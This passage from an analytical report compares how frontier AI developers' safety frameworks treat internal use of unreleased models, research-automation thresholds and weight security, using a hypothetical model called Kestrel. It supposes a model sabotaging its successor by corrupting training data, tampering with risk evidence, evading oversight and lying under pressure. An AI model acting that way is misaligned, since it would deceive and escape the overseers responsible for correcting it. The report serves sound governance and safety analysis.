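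Meta's cybersecurity rules are more specific. Meta rates a model separately for each way it might be deployed, including internally. It first tests the model on simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High, and "such deployment will not be implemented" until Meta has finished harder tests. Read literally, this rule would have kept Kestrel from the thirty researchers in May if it had reached that threshold in April and the harder tests were still unfinished.

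The tests for internal deployment may be too easy to pass, though. Meta assesses the base model for internal use, but adds software and tools when it tests for its products and for outside programmers. Meta's own engineers are likely to connect a model to powerful tools as well. Kestrel might look harmless when tested without tools and then prove much more capable in June, once it could run code and experiments.

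### Meta's threshold for automated research

Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026. It defines this as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have major effects on the world, with no realistic way to regain that power. Because the possible disasters are hard to foresee, Meta concentrates on two controls whose failure would make many of them possible: the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and to monitor the model in operation.

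Automated research threatens the first of these controls. In Meta's scenario, AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. This could happen even if Meta never released a model, because the acceleration would come from its own research.

Meta tests for the danger in two stages. If a model can consistently complete software tasks that take an experienced professional two hours or more, Meta gives it harder tests. Anthropic once planned to settle the details of its affirmative case when models reached a similar level, tasks of two to eight hours. In the second stage, Meta looks for either a model that can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta or AI progress that has become substantially faster than in the past.

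Meta suggests measuring that acceleration by how soon a model reaches the top of new public benchmarks. Progress would count as substantially faster if this happened within six months of publication for at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields. Outsiders could check this measure for a released model, but it depends on how hard benchmark designers make their tests as well as on how fast research is moving. It is also weak evidence of whether Meta's evaluators are keeping up, and the danger in the scenario is that they won't.

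If a model could substantially contribute to the loss-of-control scenario, Meta analyzes it further, including through safety cases, to decide whether it is High or Critical. The rules for that level then apply, and for this risk probably cover use by staff. Meta says that cyber and weapons disasters are more likely to come from hostile users of its released models, while loss of control could happen "with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment".

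Meta says much less about which safeguards would be sufficient. It plans to expand its systems for detecting dangerous behaviour, prepare safety cases in advance, research ways to keep models monitorable, and track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress. It does not require engineers to review a model's code or keep the model away from its successor's training data. For some risks it is still studying, it expects to need new systems to monitor how staff use internally deployed models.

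Under the framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The 2025 version gave this power to an unnamed "leadership team".

### What Meta reports about internal use

Meta also promises to "regularly assess" the risk of catastrophe from internal use. It will summarise the results for the relevant authorities in an internal-use risk report, but only "as appropriate", and it does not set a schedule. The report will draw on monitoring and on tests designed for the dangers of internal use.

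The public may not learn about internal use until Meta releases the model and publishes a preparedness report, which must include evidence about risks observed during earlier internal deployment. For Kestrel, the public would first read about the work done since May in September, and might never read about it if Meta didn't release the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports, in contrast, have to cover some unreleased models.

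### xAI: one sentence, later removed

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from February 2025, was meant to apply only to "future models not currently in development". It therefore exempted every model that xAI's staff were already using or training. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, no longer confined itself to future models in its introduction and covered malicious use and loss of control.

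On December 30, xAI replaced that document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote partly to comply with California's new law. The deployment section contained this sentence: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout."

xAI's sentence named internal use, required a review and set a deadline. It also focused on the risk of a model escaping oversight, which is more relevant to use by staff than the risk of a stranger asking for help with a weapon. But xAI did not define "extensive", so thirty researchers could probably have started using Kestrel without a review. xAI also did not say who would conduct the review or what result would stop the rollout.

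xAI did set a numerical limit for one related danger. It would accept a model for "system deployment" if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The limit is generous, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. xAI did not say whether it also applied to a system for its own employees.

xAI relied heavily on public scrutiny to manage the risk of loss of control. Grok answers people on the social network X, where anyone can see and criticise its replies, and xAI said that watching these exchanges helped it find risks faster. This method cannot work for a model that only employees use. xAI also said it might publish the share of its code that its own models wrote, or other measures of research automation, but it did not make any safeguard depend on these figures.

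xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, and the sentence about internal use was gone. So were the numerical limit on dishonesty and the proposal to publish figures on research automation. Neither version has a research-automation threshold.

xAI replaced the sentence with a broader condition. It will proceed with the development, sale or "use of the model" only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This wording does not exclude use by staff. Taken alone, it would require xAI to decide whether Kestrel's risks were acceptable before any researcher used the model, whether or not the rollout was extensive.

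However, xAI says it performs the evaluations behind this decision before the "wider deployment" of a model, and requires them before public release. A small internal deployment could therefore come before the evaluations meant to justify it. xAI also says it "may" run smaller tests if a model's use, or its integration into xAI's systems, materially increases risk. This could apply in June, when engineers let Kestrel run experiments and prepare training data, but xAI does not promise to run the tests.

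The 2026 version covers more kinds of use, but is harder to hold xAI to. Under the old sentence, an employee could at least ask whether a review took place before the whole company got access.

### Microsoft and Amazon

METR's comparisons of March and December 2025 both include Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, under the same titles. The extracts METR quotes show which dangers each company tracks and how it describes its main duty, but a framework could contain a rule for staff that METR doesn't quote.

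Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. According to METR, Microsoft tracks weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research and development. It uses the ratings to inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment". If "deployment" includes internal use, Microsoft would have to consider Kestrel's rating before the researchers started work in May. If it means only release, the rating might not matter until September.

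Amazon has a separate threshold for automated AI research. When tests show that a model has crossed one of Amazon's thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". Because this duty begins with a test result, it could apply to Kestrel in April, months before the model's release. But Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate, and those designed for customer use might be enough.

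### Magic, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver

Magic has the clearest reason among the smaller developers to think about internal use, because it can use its coding models to build the next ones. Its AGI Readiness Policy covers the dangers of models that can do AI research and models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. METR quotes Magic's promise to develop detailed tests for these dangers "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Magic describes the capability levels in the policy as illustrative.

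NVIDIA categorizes risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. This approach could distinguish an internal agent that works alone from an assistant that drafts emails. But METR did not count NVIDIA among the companies with capability thresholds, and it does not include automated research in the risks it lists for NVIDIA.

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, also has no capability thresholds in its framework, by METR's count. The framework deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory decisions, and METR notes that it focuses on risks to Cohere's enterprise users. Those risks are very different from the risk of a misaligned model tampering with Cohere's own research.

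G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, began with two thresholds, one for biological threats and one for cyberattacks. Each calls for "strict, proactive measures", which could in principle include limits on staff. Naver, a South Korean internet company, lists loss of control as well as misuse, so its framework covers a danger that can arise without outside users. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework and does not list automated research among the risks for either company.

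None of the twelve developers that METR listed in December 2025 is Chinese. METR separately listed Zhipu AI among the signatories of the Seoul commitments without a framework. This suggests that leading Chinese companies had not published comparable documents by then, although some may have published their rules under another name or adopted some since.

### Three kinds of silence

When a company does not mention its staff, the surrounding words can still indicate whether a rule covers them.

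xAI trains its "publicly deployed models" to decline requests that show clear criminal intent. It does not promise to train internal versions the same way, and readers have little basis for assuming that it does. The company might have good reasons to give its testers a model that refuses nothing, but it could also give that model to every engineer without contradicting its statement about public models.

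In December 2025, xAI applied its limit on dishonesty to "system deployment" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether the limit covers internal use. It is also unclear whether Magic's promise about "deploying" its coding models does. If a dispute arises, either company can choose the narrower meaning, as OpenAI did with its clause on large-scale internal deployment.

xAI now applies its risk management process "throughout the entire model lifecycle", but only "as appropriate". This wording gives Kestrel's developer nothing specific to do in May, although it seems to offer the most protection because it covers the months between training and release. xAI also sets a general condition on the "use" of a model, so its framework partly addresses internal use, but it has not turned that condition into a specific duty for internal deployment.

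### Why do companies leave these gaps?

A company may see little danger in letting its staff use models that are far behind the most advanced ones. xAI made a similar argument about cyberattacks in December 2025, when it said it relied on its basic refusal policy because its models were less able than a human professional. By June 2026, xAI thought that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. If weak models had been the reason xAI said little about internal use, it should have strengthened its rule on internal use at that point, but it removed the rule. Weak models may still explain why some smaller developers say little, though METR does not quote any of them giving this reason.

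The texts better support the idea that companies designed their thresholds around outsiders. Every scenario in Meta's first framework concerned people who might use a model for an attack. When Meta added loss of control, it also defined internal deployment separately and promised reports on internal use. Cohere's focus on its customers also fits this idea.

Concern about a misaligned model only partly explains whether a company restricts its own use of that model. Meta's first framework dealt only with attackers, yet it had the stricter limits on staff access because Meta wanted to prevent theft. xAI tracked loss of control from its first draft onwards but did not keep a specific rule for staff.

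Some companies may want to keep their discretion over internal use. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may" preserve it, and Meta's remark that development needs broad access shows why a company would value it. xAI's motive is uncertain. It added its sentence on internal use in a document written to comply with California's law, then dropped it from one that borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The sentence may have been lost when xAI redrafted for different rules. Either way, xAI is now freer to decide when its staff can start using a model.

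The table gives the 2026 versions for Meta and xAI. For the other seven companies, it follows METR's comparison of December 2025.

| Developer | Document and version replaced | Wording most relevant to staff | Research-automation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026; replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 | Deployment includes internal deployment, but not every requirement applies to it | Yes: the work of a senior research engineer, or much faster AI progress |
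| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026; replaced the version of December 2025 | "Use" of a model only if xAI finds the risks acceptable | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Risk ratings inform decisions about "deployment" | Yes, as part of advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Safeguards follow when a model crosses a threshold | Yes |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Magic will develop tests before "deploying" coding models | Yes, but illustrative |
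| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Risk depends partly on intended use and autonomy | None listed |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Focus on risks to enterprise users | None listed |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | "Strict, proactive measures" at each threshold | None listed |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Covers loss of control as well as misuse | None listed |

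## Why are internal duties tied to AI systems that automate AI research?

Developers have usually tied rules written specifically for internal use to a research-automation threshold, a capability threshold defined by how far AI systems can do or speed up AI research and development. Google's review before high-risk internal deployment is partly tied to such a threshold, as was Anthropic's affirmative case about misalignment. The main exception is OpenAI, which tied its internal safeguards to hacking ability.

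### Why release is the wrong moment

A developer can reasonably build most of its safeguards against weapons misuse for the day of release, when strangers get access. Automated research is different because the developer is best placed to use its own model to improve AI. It has the computing power to run the model at scale and can start as soon as the model works. If Kestrel doubles the speed of its developer's research, it does so over the summer, and the public release in September adds little to that effect.

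Anthropic gave two reasons when it set its first research-automation threshold in October 2024. Automated research could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and it might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. OpenAI made a similar argument about speed in 2025, warning that its oversight practices might no longer catch new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system.

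Anthropic's old testing schedule shows how a company could fall behind. From October 2024, the schedule required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. Effective compute measures progress by combining the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The earlier limit had been three months, and Anthropic found that this made its teams test often at the expense of thoroughness.

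If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples about every seven and a half months. If progress then doubled in speed, effective compute would quadruple in less than four months, and testers would have half as long for each assessment. Anthropic had already found a three-month cycle too short.

A model that does research could also sabotage its successors. Anthropic expects this risk to be greatest, in the near term, inside major AI companies. It adds that once AI has automated research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether AI had tampered with the evidence.

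Faster AI research could overwhelm a company's testers even if every model followed its instructions. Sabotage requires a model with bad aims or bad training, but it can happen even when research moves at its usual pace. Developers have often used a single threshold for both dangers, although most of their definitions measure only how much research AI can do or how fast research is progressing.

Research-automation thresholds could cover sciences other than AI. Anthropic's 2026 threshold includes any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, which probably suits current systems' strengths and is easier to assess. It also thinks faster AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

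### From self-replication to automated research

In September 2023 Anthropic was more concerned that a model might copy itself and spread. A model met one part of the ASL-3 definition if it had a 50% success rate on tasks testing basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world when nobody was trying to stop it. Anthropic did not expect such a model to escape by itself and thought it would probably fail to get past even simple security measures.

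Automated research appeared in that version only as an early guess about what ASL-4 might involve. Anthropic's concern was the theft of a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". The definition did not mention what the model might do for Anthropic's own researchers.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint and made automated research a full threshold. It explained that it had originally chosen self-replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The new checkpoint was based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model fell short of it, Anthropic could treat the research-automation threshold as out of reach without testing for it directly.

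OpenAI made a similar change six months later, when it split its old category of model autonomy into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication. Only self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI thought the other two were not understood well enough, but that self-improvement posed the distinct danger of a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

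The newer research-automation thresholds are more relevant to internal use because they concern work that staff give a model every day. Replication tests concern what a model could do after it left the company's computers.

### How the definitions compare

The table sets out the thresholds of the three developers that define them in most detail.

| Developer and period | Threshold | What the AI system must do |
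|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | AI R&D | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher |
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate effective scaling, so that one year brings two average years of 2018–2024 growth |
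| Anthropic, February 2026 | Automated R&D | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Automated R&D | Be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Automated R&D | Meet the same replacement test, or double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate achieved without AI's help |
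| OpenAI, since April 2025 | High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Lower ML R&D level | Have been used to accelerate AI development, with a substantial increase in the pace of AI progress |
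| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Higher ML R&D level | Be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

Some of these definitions compare an AI system with human workers, and others measure the speed of research. A developer can test a model against a worker's tasks before giving it to staff. It can forecast an increase in research speed, but can confirm one only after staff have used the model for some time.

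Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was hard to meet, even though it concerned a junior job, because a model had to "fully" automate the work. If Kestrel wrote and debugged experiments faster than any junior researcher but lost track of projects after a few days, Anthropic could have concluded that it did not meet the threshold. Anthropic at first planned to judge this by performance on representative tasks, but the May 2025 version of its framework no longer specified a method.

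OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much the model helps, so Kestrel could reach it even if people still chose every experiment. But the help must match an experienced engineer's, so it is unclear whether a model would reach High or AI R&D-4 first.

OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, requires a much larger increase in research speed than Anthropic's test. OpenAI gives the example of making the improvement from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. A company that had doubled its research speed could meet Anthropic's test but would be far below OpenAI's fivefold increase. OpenAI also requires the pace to be sustained for several months, which further delays when a company reaches the threshold. At that speed, a company would produce about three new generations of models in three months.

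OpenAI labels this measure a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could come earlier, but OpenAI doesn't define it further.

In Anthropic's current replacement test, competitive cost means within a factor of five of the cost of human researchers. A model that could do all the research at ten times the human cost would not meet the threshold. If computing became cheaper, the same model could cross the threshold without any improvement in its abilities.

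### Why double the rate means 81× and not 18×

Anthropic explains its speed test with an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power for training, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold increase in effective compute:

3 × 3 = 9

To double the rate of progress, a company has to fit two ordinary years into one. Growth of this kind compounds, so the second year multiplies the result of the first:

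9 × 9 = 81

If ordinary progress is a ninefold increase each year, an 18-fold increase is twice as large but equals only about 1.3 years of progress. Anthropic uses the ninefold figure as an illustration, not as an estimate of current progress.

Anthropic based its earlier threshold, AI R&D-5, on an estimate of past growth. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. Two years at that rate would give 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

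Squaring makes the threshold sensitive to errors in the estimate of ordinary growth. Anthropic described its figure for improvements after training as an informal estimate. If the true figure was two instead of three, ordinary growth was about 24-fold and the threshold should have been about 550-fold, less than half the value calculated from the original numbers.

The 81-fold example also requires algorithmic progress to more than double. Automated research can improve algorithms directly, but it cannot quickly build data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year (3 × 27 = 81), which is equal to three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

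Anthropic warns that doubled productivity is not the same as a doubled rate of progress, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. Kestrel's thirty researchers might run twice as many experiments in May but progress only slightly faster, for instance if most of the extra experiments were less promising. So reports that AI has made staff more productive don't show that a company has reached the threshold.

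### The July 2026 clarification

In February 2026 Anthropic compared the pace of AI progress with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. This baseline has the advantage of staying the same, but it does not account for how fast research would be moving now without AI. In April Anthropic switched to comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. To meet the threshold, progress had to be double that rate, and automation had to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

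The April wording was hard to apply if progress continued at its usual speed, or even slowed, while AI prevented a much sharper slowdown. In July Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it "could".

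Suppose a chip shortage stops the growth of computing power. Without AI's help, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, through better algorithms. Kestrel speeds up the work on algorithms enough to restore the usual ninefold growth. This doubles the rate of progress without AI, because it fits two years of threefold growth into one. Anthropic arguably would have crossed the threshold under the April wording. It has not crossed it under the July wording, which requires doubling the usual ninefold rate, and that would take 81-fold growth in a year.

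Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then speed up the work further. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep slowing research as much as AI accelerates it, progress will most likely continue at the same rate. This is a reasonable answer to the danger that new capabilities will appear faster than the company can test them, because testers would face roughly the same pace as before.

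### What a steady pace can hide

The clarification does less to address sabotage. In the chip-shortage example, the overall rate of progress looks normal, but half of that progress depends on Kestrel. Kestrel has as much opportunity to tamper with its successors as it would if research were speeding up, and the researchers may understand less of the work they are approving.

Anthropic's policy partly covers this danger with a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems. That threshold depends on how heavily the company relies on its AI systems and what they can access, so it applies however fast research is progressing. But some of Anthropic's strictest promises, including its mandatory outside review and its conditional commitments to delay development, depend on crossing the automated R&D threshold. A company that relied on AI for much of its research but progressed at the usual pace would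 not trigger them.

The replacement test would apply to a company that could automate all of its research, even if progress was flat. It would not cover models that do a large share of the research but cannot do all of it.

A steady pace can also change quickly. If the chip shortage ended and computing power again grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year with Kestrel's help. That is one and a half times the old rate of progress, still well short of the threshold. The company would already be using Kestrel in its research by then, and the testers would have to handle the faster pace without any of the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

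Both of Anthropic's comparisons involve judgement. Once researchers use AI every day, nobody can observe how fast research would go without it, so Anthropic has to estimate that speed. It also has to decide when AI's contributions became "significant". A later date could add years of faster progress to the baseline that progress has to exceed, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it rewrote the definition in February, April and July. Each change can be defended on its own, but Anthropic's repeated revisions as its models approach the threshold raise doubts about whether the threshold will ever bind the company. The July change is the clearest example because it removed a case that the April wording could have covered.

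### The developers' own measurements

The developers decide for themselves whether they have reached these thresholds, using tests they run and records of their research. Anthropic, for example, determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4.

Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 had an August score of 62.8% on the test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. The score is relevant to the replacement test, but it does not show how close Anthropic is to crossing the threshold or what share of the research staff Model 2 could replace. The last tasks a model learns may be the ones on which the rest of the research depends, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The score also does not show whether the model could do the work at a competitive cost.

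In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that AI was automating parts of its research without significantly accelerating the whole. Both can be true because speeding up one step does little if researchers still spend most of their time on others. But Google set no figure for a "substantial" acceleration, so outsiders can't tell how much faster its research would have to become to change Google's conclusion.

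Developers have the best evidence about their own research, because only they can see how staff use unreleased models, how many experiments succeed, and how long a new model takes to build. But they have conflicting incentives. A company might want to tell investors that AI is transforming its research, yet prefer to conclude that it has not crossed a threshold that triggers outside review or delay.

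GovAI considered Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap valuable for transparency, but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". METR's critical review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's February report was an early outside check on one of these self-reported judgements.

Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's older speed test because it concerned the world's most capable model, and Anthropic took two of its three growth factors from published estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The current test concerns "aggregate capabilities", with no prescribed way to measure them, and requires an estimate of how much of the increase is due to automation. It is better suited to the question Anthropic wants to answer, but much harder for anyone else to verify.

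### Does the trigger come too late?

A critic could object that these thresholds trigger safeguards only after the danger has arrived. Google's lower level depends on a model having already accelerated research. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. If a company waits for such evidence, the model will already have been building its successors while safeguards would have been most useful.

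The objection is even stronger for sabotage. Anthropic says a system can pose this danger with only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, provided people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. Kestrel could insert a flaw into its successor's training data in June even if it had not sped up anyone's research.

The developers have partial answers. Anthropic's speed threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubled rate, and its replacement test depends on what models could do. OpenAI has a leading indicator and a High level that comes before Critical. It says that by High it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. High serves as a warning, though OpenAI requires only security controls when a model reaches it.

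These answers address acceleration better than sabotage. A forecast of the rate of progress can give a company time to prepare for faster research, but even a good one does little to show whether the model doing the work is trustworthy. Anthropic and Google have responded by adding separate thresholds for misalignment and stealth. OpenAI still relies mainly on its cybersecurity threshold.

Another defence is that early triggers can give false alarms. Anthropic's experience with its self-replication threshold supports this, since the company later decided that models at that level did not need the safeguards it had attached. Repeated false alarms can slow useful work, including safety research, and they make it easier for managers to dismiss the next one.

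In 2023 Anthropic designed its tests to detect warning signs and trigger safeguards before a model became dangerous. It set a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute and tested after every fourfold increase. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model should not have been able to become dangerous without a warning. A year later Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be.

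That is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but not a reason to have no earlier threshold. Uncertainty about how close a model is to danger would normally call for a wider margin. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic had two earlier markers, the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour tasks and the entry-level researcher threshold. Both were easier to test than a whole field's rate of progress, and Anthropic's current automated R&D threshold has no equivalent of either.

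Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements, but has not yet done so. It could base them on how staff use a model, which a company can know from the first day. Anthropic's Risk Report rule on large-scale, fully autonomous research already works this way, and applies regardless of how fast the company's research is progressing.

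## Does protecting model weights make internal use safe?

Weight security applies to unreleased models more consistently than any other safeguard in the frameworks, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. METR found a commitment to weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025, all except Naver's. But theft is only one way a model used inside a company can lead to harm.

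Kestrel is already worth stealing in March, a month before its training ends and six months before its release. The filters its developer plans for September would not restrain a thief, who could run the model without them. Magic gives a similar reason for emphasizing security, saying that refusals and output monitoring generally work only while the developer has secure possession of the model.

### The RAND security levels

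Several developers describe their security using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
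| 4 | The most capable state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same kind of organisation, when the theft is one of its top priorities |

The scale measures resistance to theft. A company could reach Level 5 without any rule about what its employees may ask a model to do.

### What developers require, and from when

| Developer | Security required | When the duty begins |
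|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | ASL-3 Security Standard at the lower weapons threshold and at AI R&D-4; ASL-4, not yet defined, at the higher thresholds | When Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | At least its existing ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds; roughly RAND Level 4 only as a recommendation to the industry | No deadline for Level 4 |
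| OpenAI, since April 2025 | The same list of security practices at High in every category; nothing yet specified for Critical | During development, once a model reaches High |
| Google, since April 2026 | Level 2 with additions for misuse; for ML R&D, version 3.0 recommended Level 3 and Level 4 | Before further development or deployment of a model that has reached a CCL |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | At first, access for small groups and protection against hacking; now "heightened access controls" | When Meta rates a model High or Critical |

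Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It expected this work to occupy 5–10% of its employees. It did not try to stop governments that specifically targeted the company, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm those governments could already do.

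Anthropic needed this standard, or an equivalent interim measure, even to store a model above the threshold. Once it met the standard, it could continue training even if the safeguards for users were not ready, so security was the most important condition before release.

OpenAI lists security practices instead of naming a security level. Employees get only the access their jobs require, several people review changes to critical infrastructure, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI wants these practices to stop external and internal adversaries, but does not say how capable those adversaries might be. An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI follows every practice without knowing whether they are meant to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

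Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a recommended security level for each critical capability level (CCL) in February 2025, to identify where preventing theft mattered most. By September, it recommended Level 2 for misuse, Level 3 for a model that had accelerated AI research and Level 4 for one that could automate it. It said the whole field would have to adopt Level 4.

Google's current framework makes adequate security a condition of further development as well as deployment. If a model has reached a misuse CCL and only staff use it, security is the only safeguard the framework requires. But Google can accept security below the recommended level, for example if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Read literally, this would let Google lower the standard for its models if other developers' security is weak.

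In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect a Critical model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so cost could have limited the protection of its most dangerous models. Microsoft is more specific about attackers. It protects High models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to RAND's Level 3.

Many of these duties begin only when the developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Kestrel's developer reaches that conclusion in April, so a thief who breaks in during March may face only ordinary security. Anthropic's baseline standard, for example, aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers.

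Developers have reduced this gap in several ways. Anthropic committed to comparing models in training with the model that had triggered ASL-3, and to pausing if one became as capable before the security was ready. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some security measures as part of normal development, before a model reaches a CCL. xAI avoided the problem in its August 2025 framework by claiming that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" regardless of a model's test results.

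### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of employees that its ASL-3 Security Standard had to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

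Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as someone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Everyone else was a "basic" insider, even a brilliant hacker in the finance department. The distinction had little to do with skill, so a careless junior engineer with standing access would have counted as sophisticated. The standard still covered employees in general, but no longer covered those best placed to steal a model.

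Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required the standard. For weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to significantly affect the risk.

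This argument has some force, because someone who finds a jailbreak can share it online in minutes without getting past the company's physical or network security. But the company cannot recall stolen weights, whereas it can patch a jailbreak or withdraw a product. A single employee who published the weights could give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. It is only partly reassuring that few employees could do this, because a criminal group needs to bribe or threaten only one of them.

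The narrower standard took effect on May 14, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. This timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic doubted it could meet the original standard. Anthropic justified the change by the nature of the threats, and outsiders cannot tell whether difficulty in complying also played a part.

The exclusion changed what Anthropic's policy required, but not necessarily what the company did. Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders to prepare for higher security levels. When it activated ASL-3, it required a second person to approve access to model weights, which would also hinder these insiders.

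A year later, Google moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic on securing models that could help people make weapons. According to frontierrisk, Google's "Security Level 2+" for misuse builds on RAND's Level 2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include teams dedicated to insider risk and background checks for people with sensitive access. frontierrisk considered this especially valuable because awareness of insider threats at AI companies was growing.

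### When the danger does not depend on theft

Anthropic justified the exclusion at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, by saying it thought the danger there generally came from sabotage by AI systems inside the company rather than from theft.

This is a sound reason not to rely on protection against theft, but it also undermines the value of the ASL-3 Security Standard at that threshold. Suppose Kestrel corrupts its successor's training data. Kestrel's weights never leave the company's computers, no outsider breaks in, and every employee who uses the model has permission. The company could fully meet a security standard designed to prevent theft and still suffer the harm that Anthropic described.

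At AI R&D-4, the safety of internal use therefore depended mostly on Anthropic's affirmative case about misalignment. Anthropic described that case in a few lines, but in its security standard it listed the attackers in scope and set out four criteria for stopping them. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the existing ASL-3 protections among its own plans but made the argument against sabotage a recommendation to the industry.

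Anthropic's reasoning could even support stronger controls on insiders. When engineers let Kestrel run experiments on the systems that hold its weights, they give it access that would make an employee a sophisticated insider. Anthropic now uses similar language in its goal of monitoring "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes would restrict both a dishonest engineer and a misaligned model.

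In Anthropic's defence, the protections it excluded were against the theft of weights. Stronger protection against employees copying files would not necessarily have included a check on the code or data a model produced.

### Testing security against three harms

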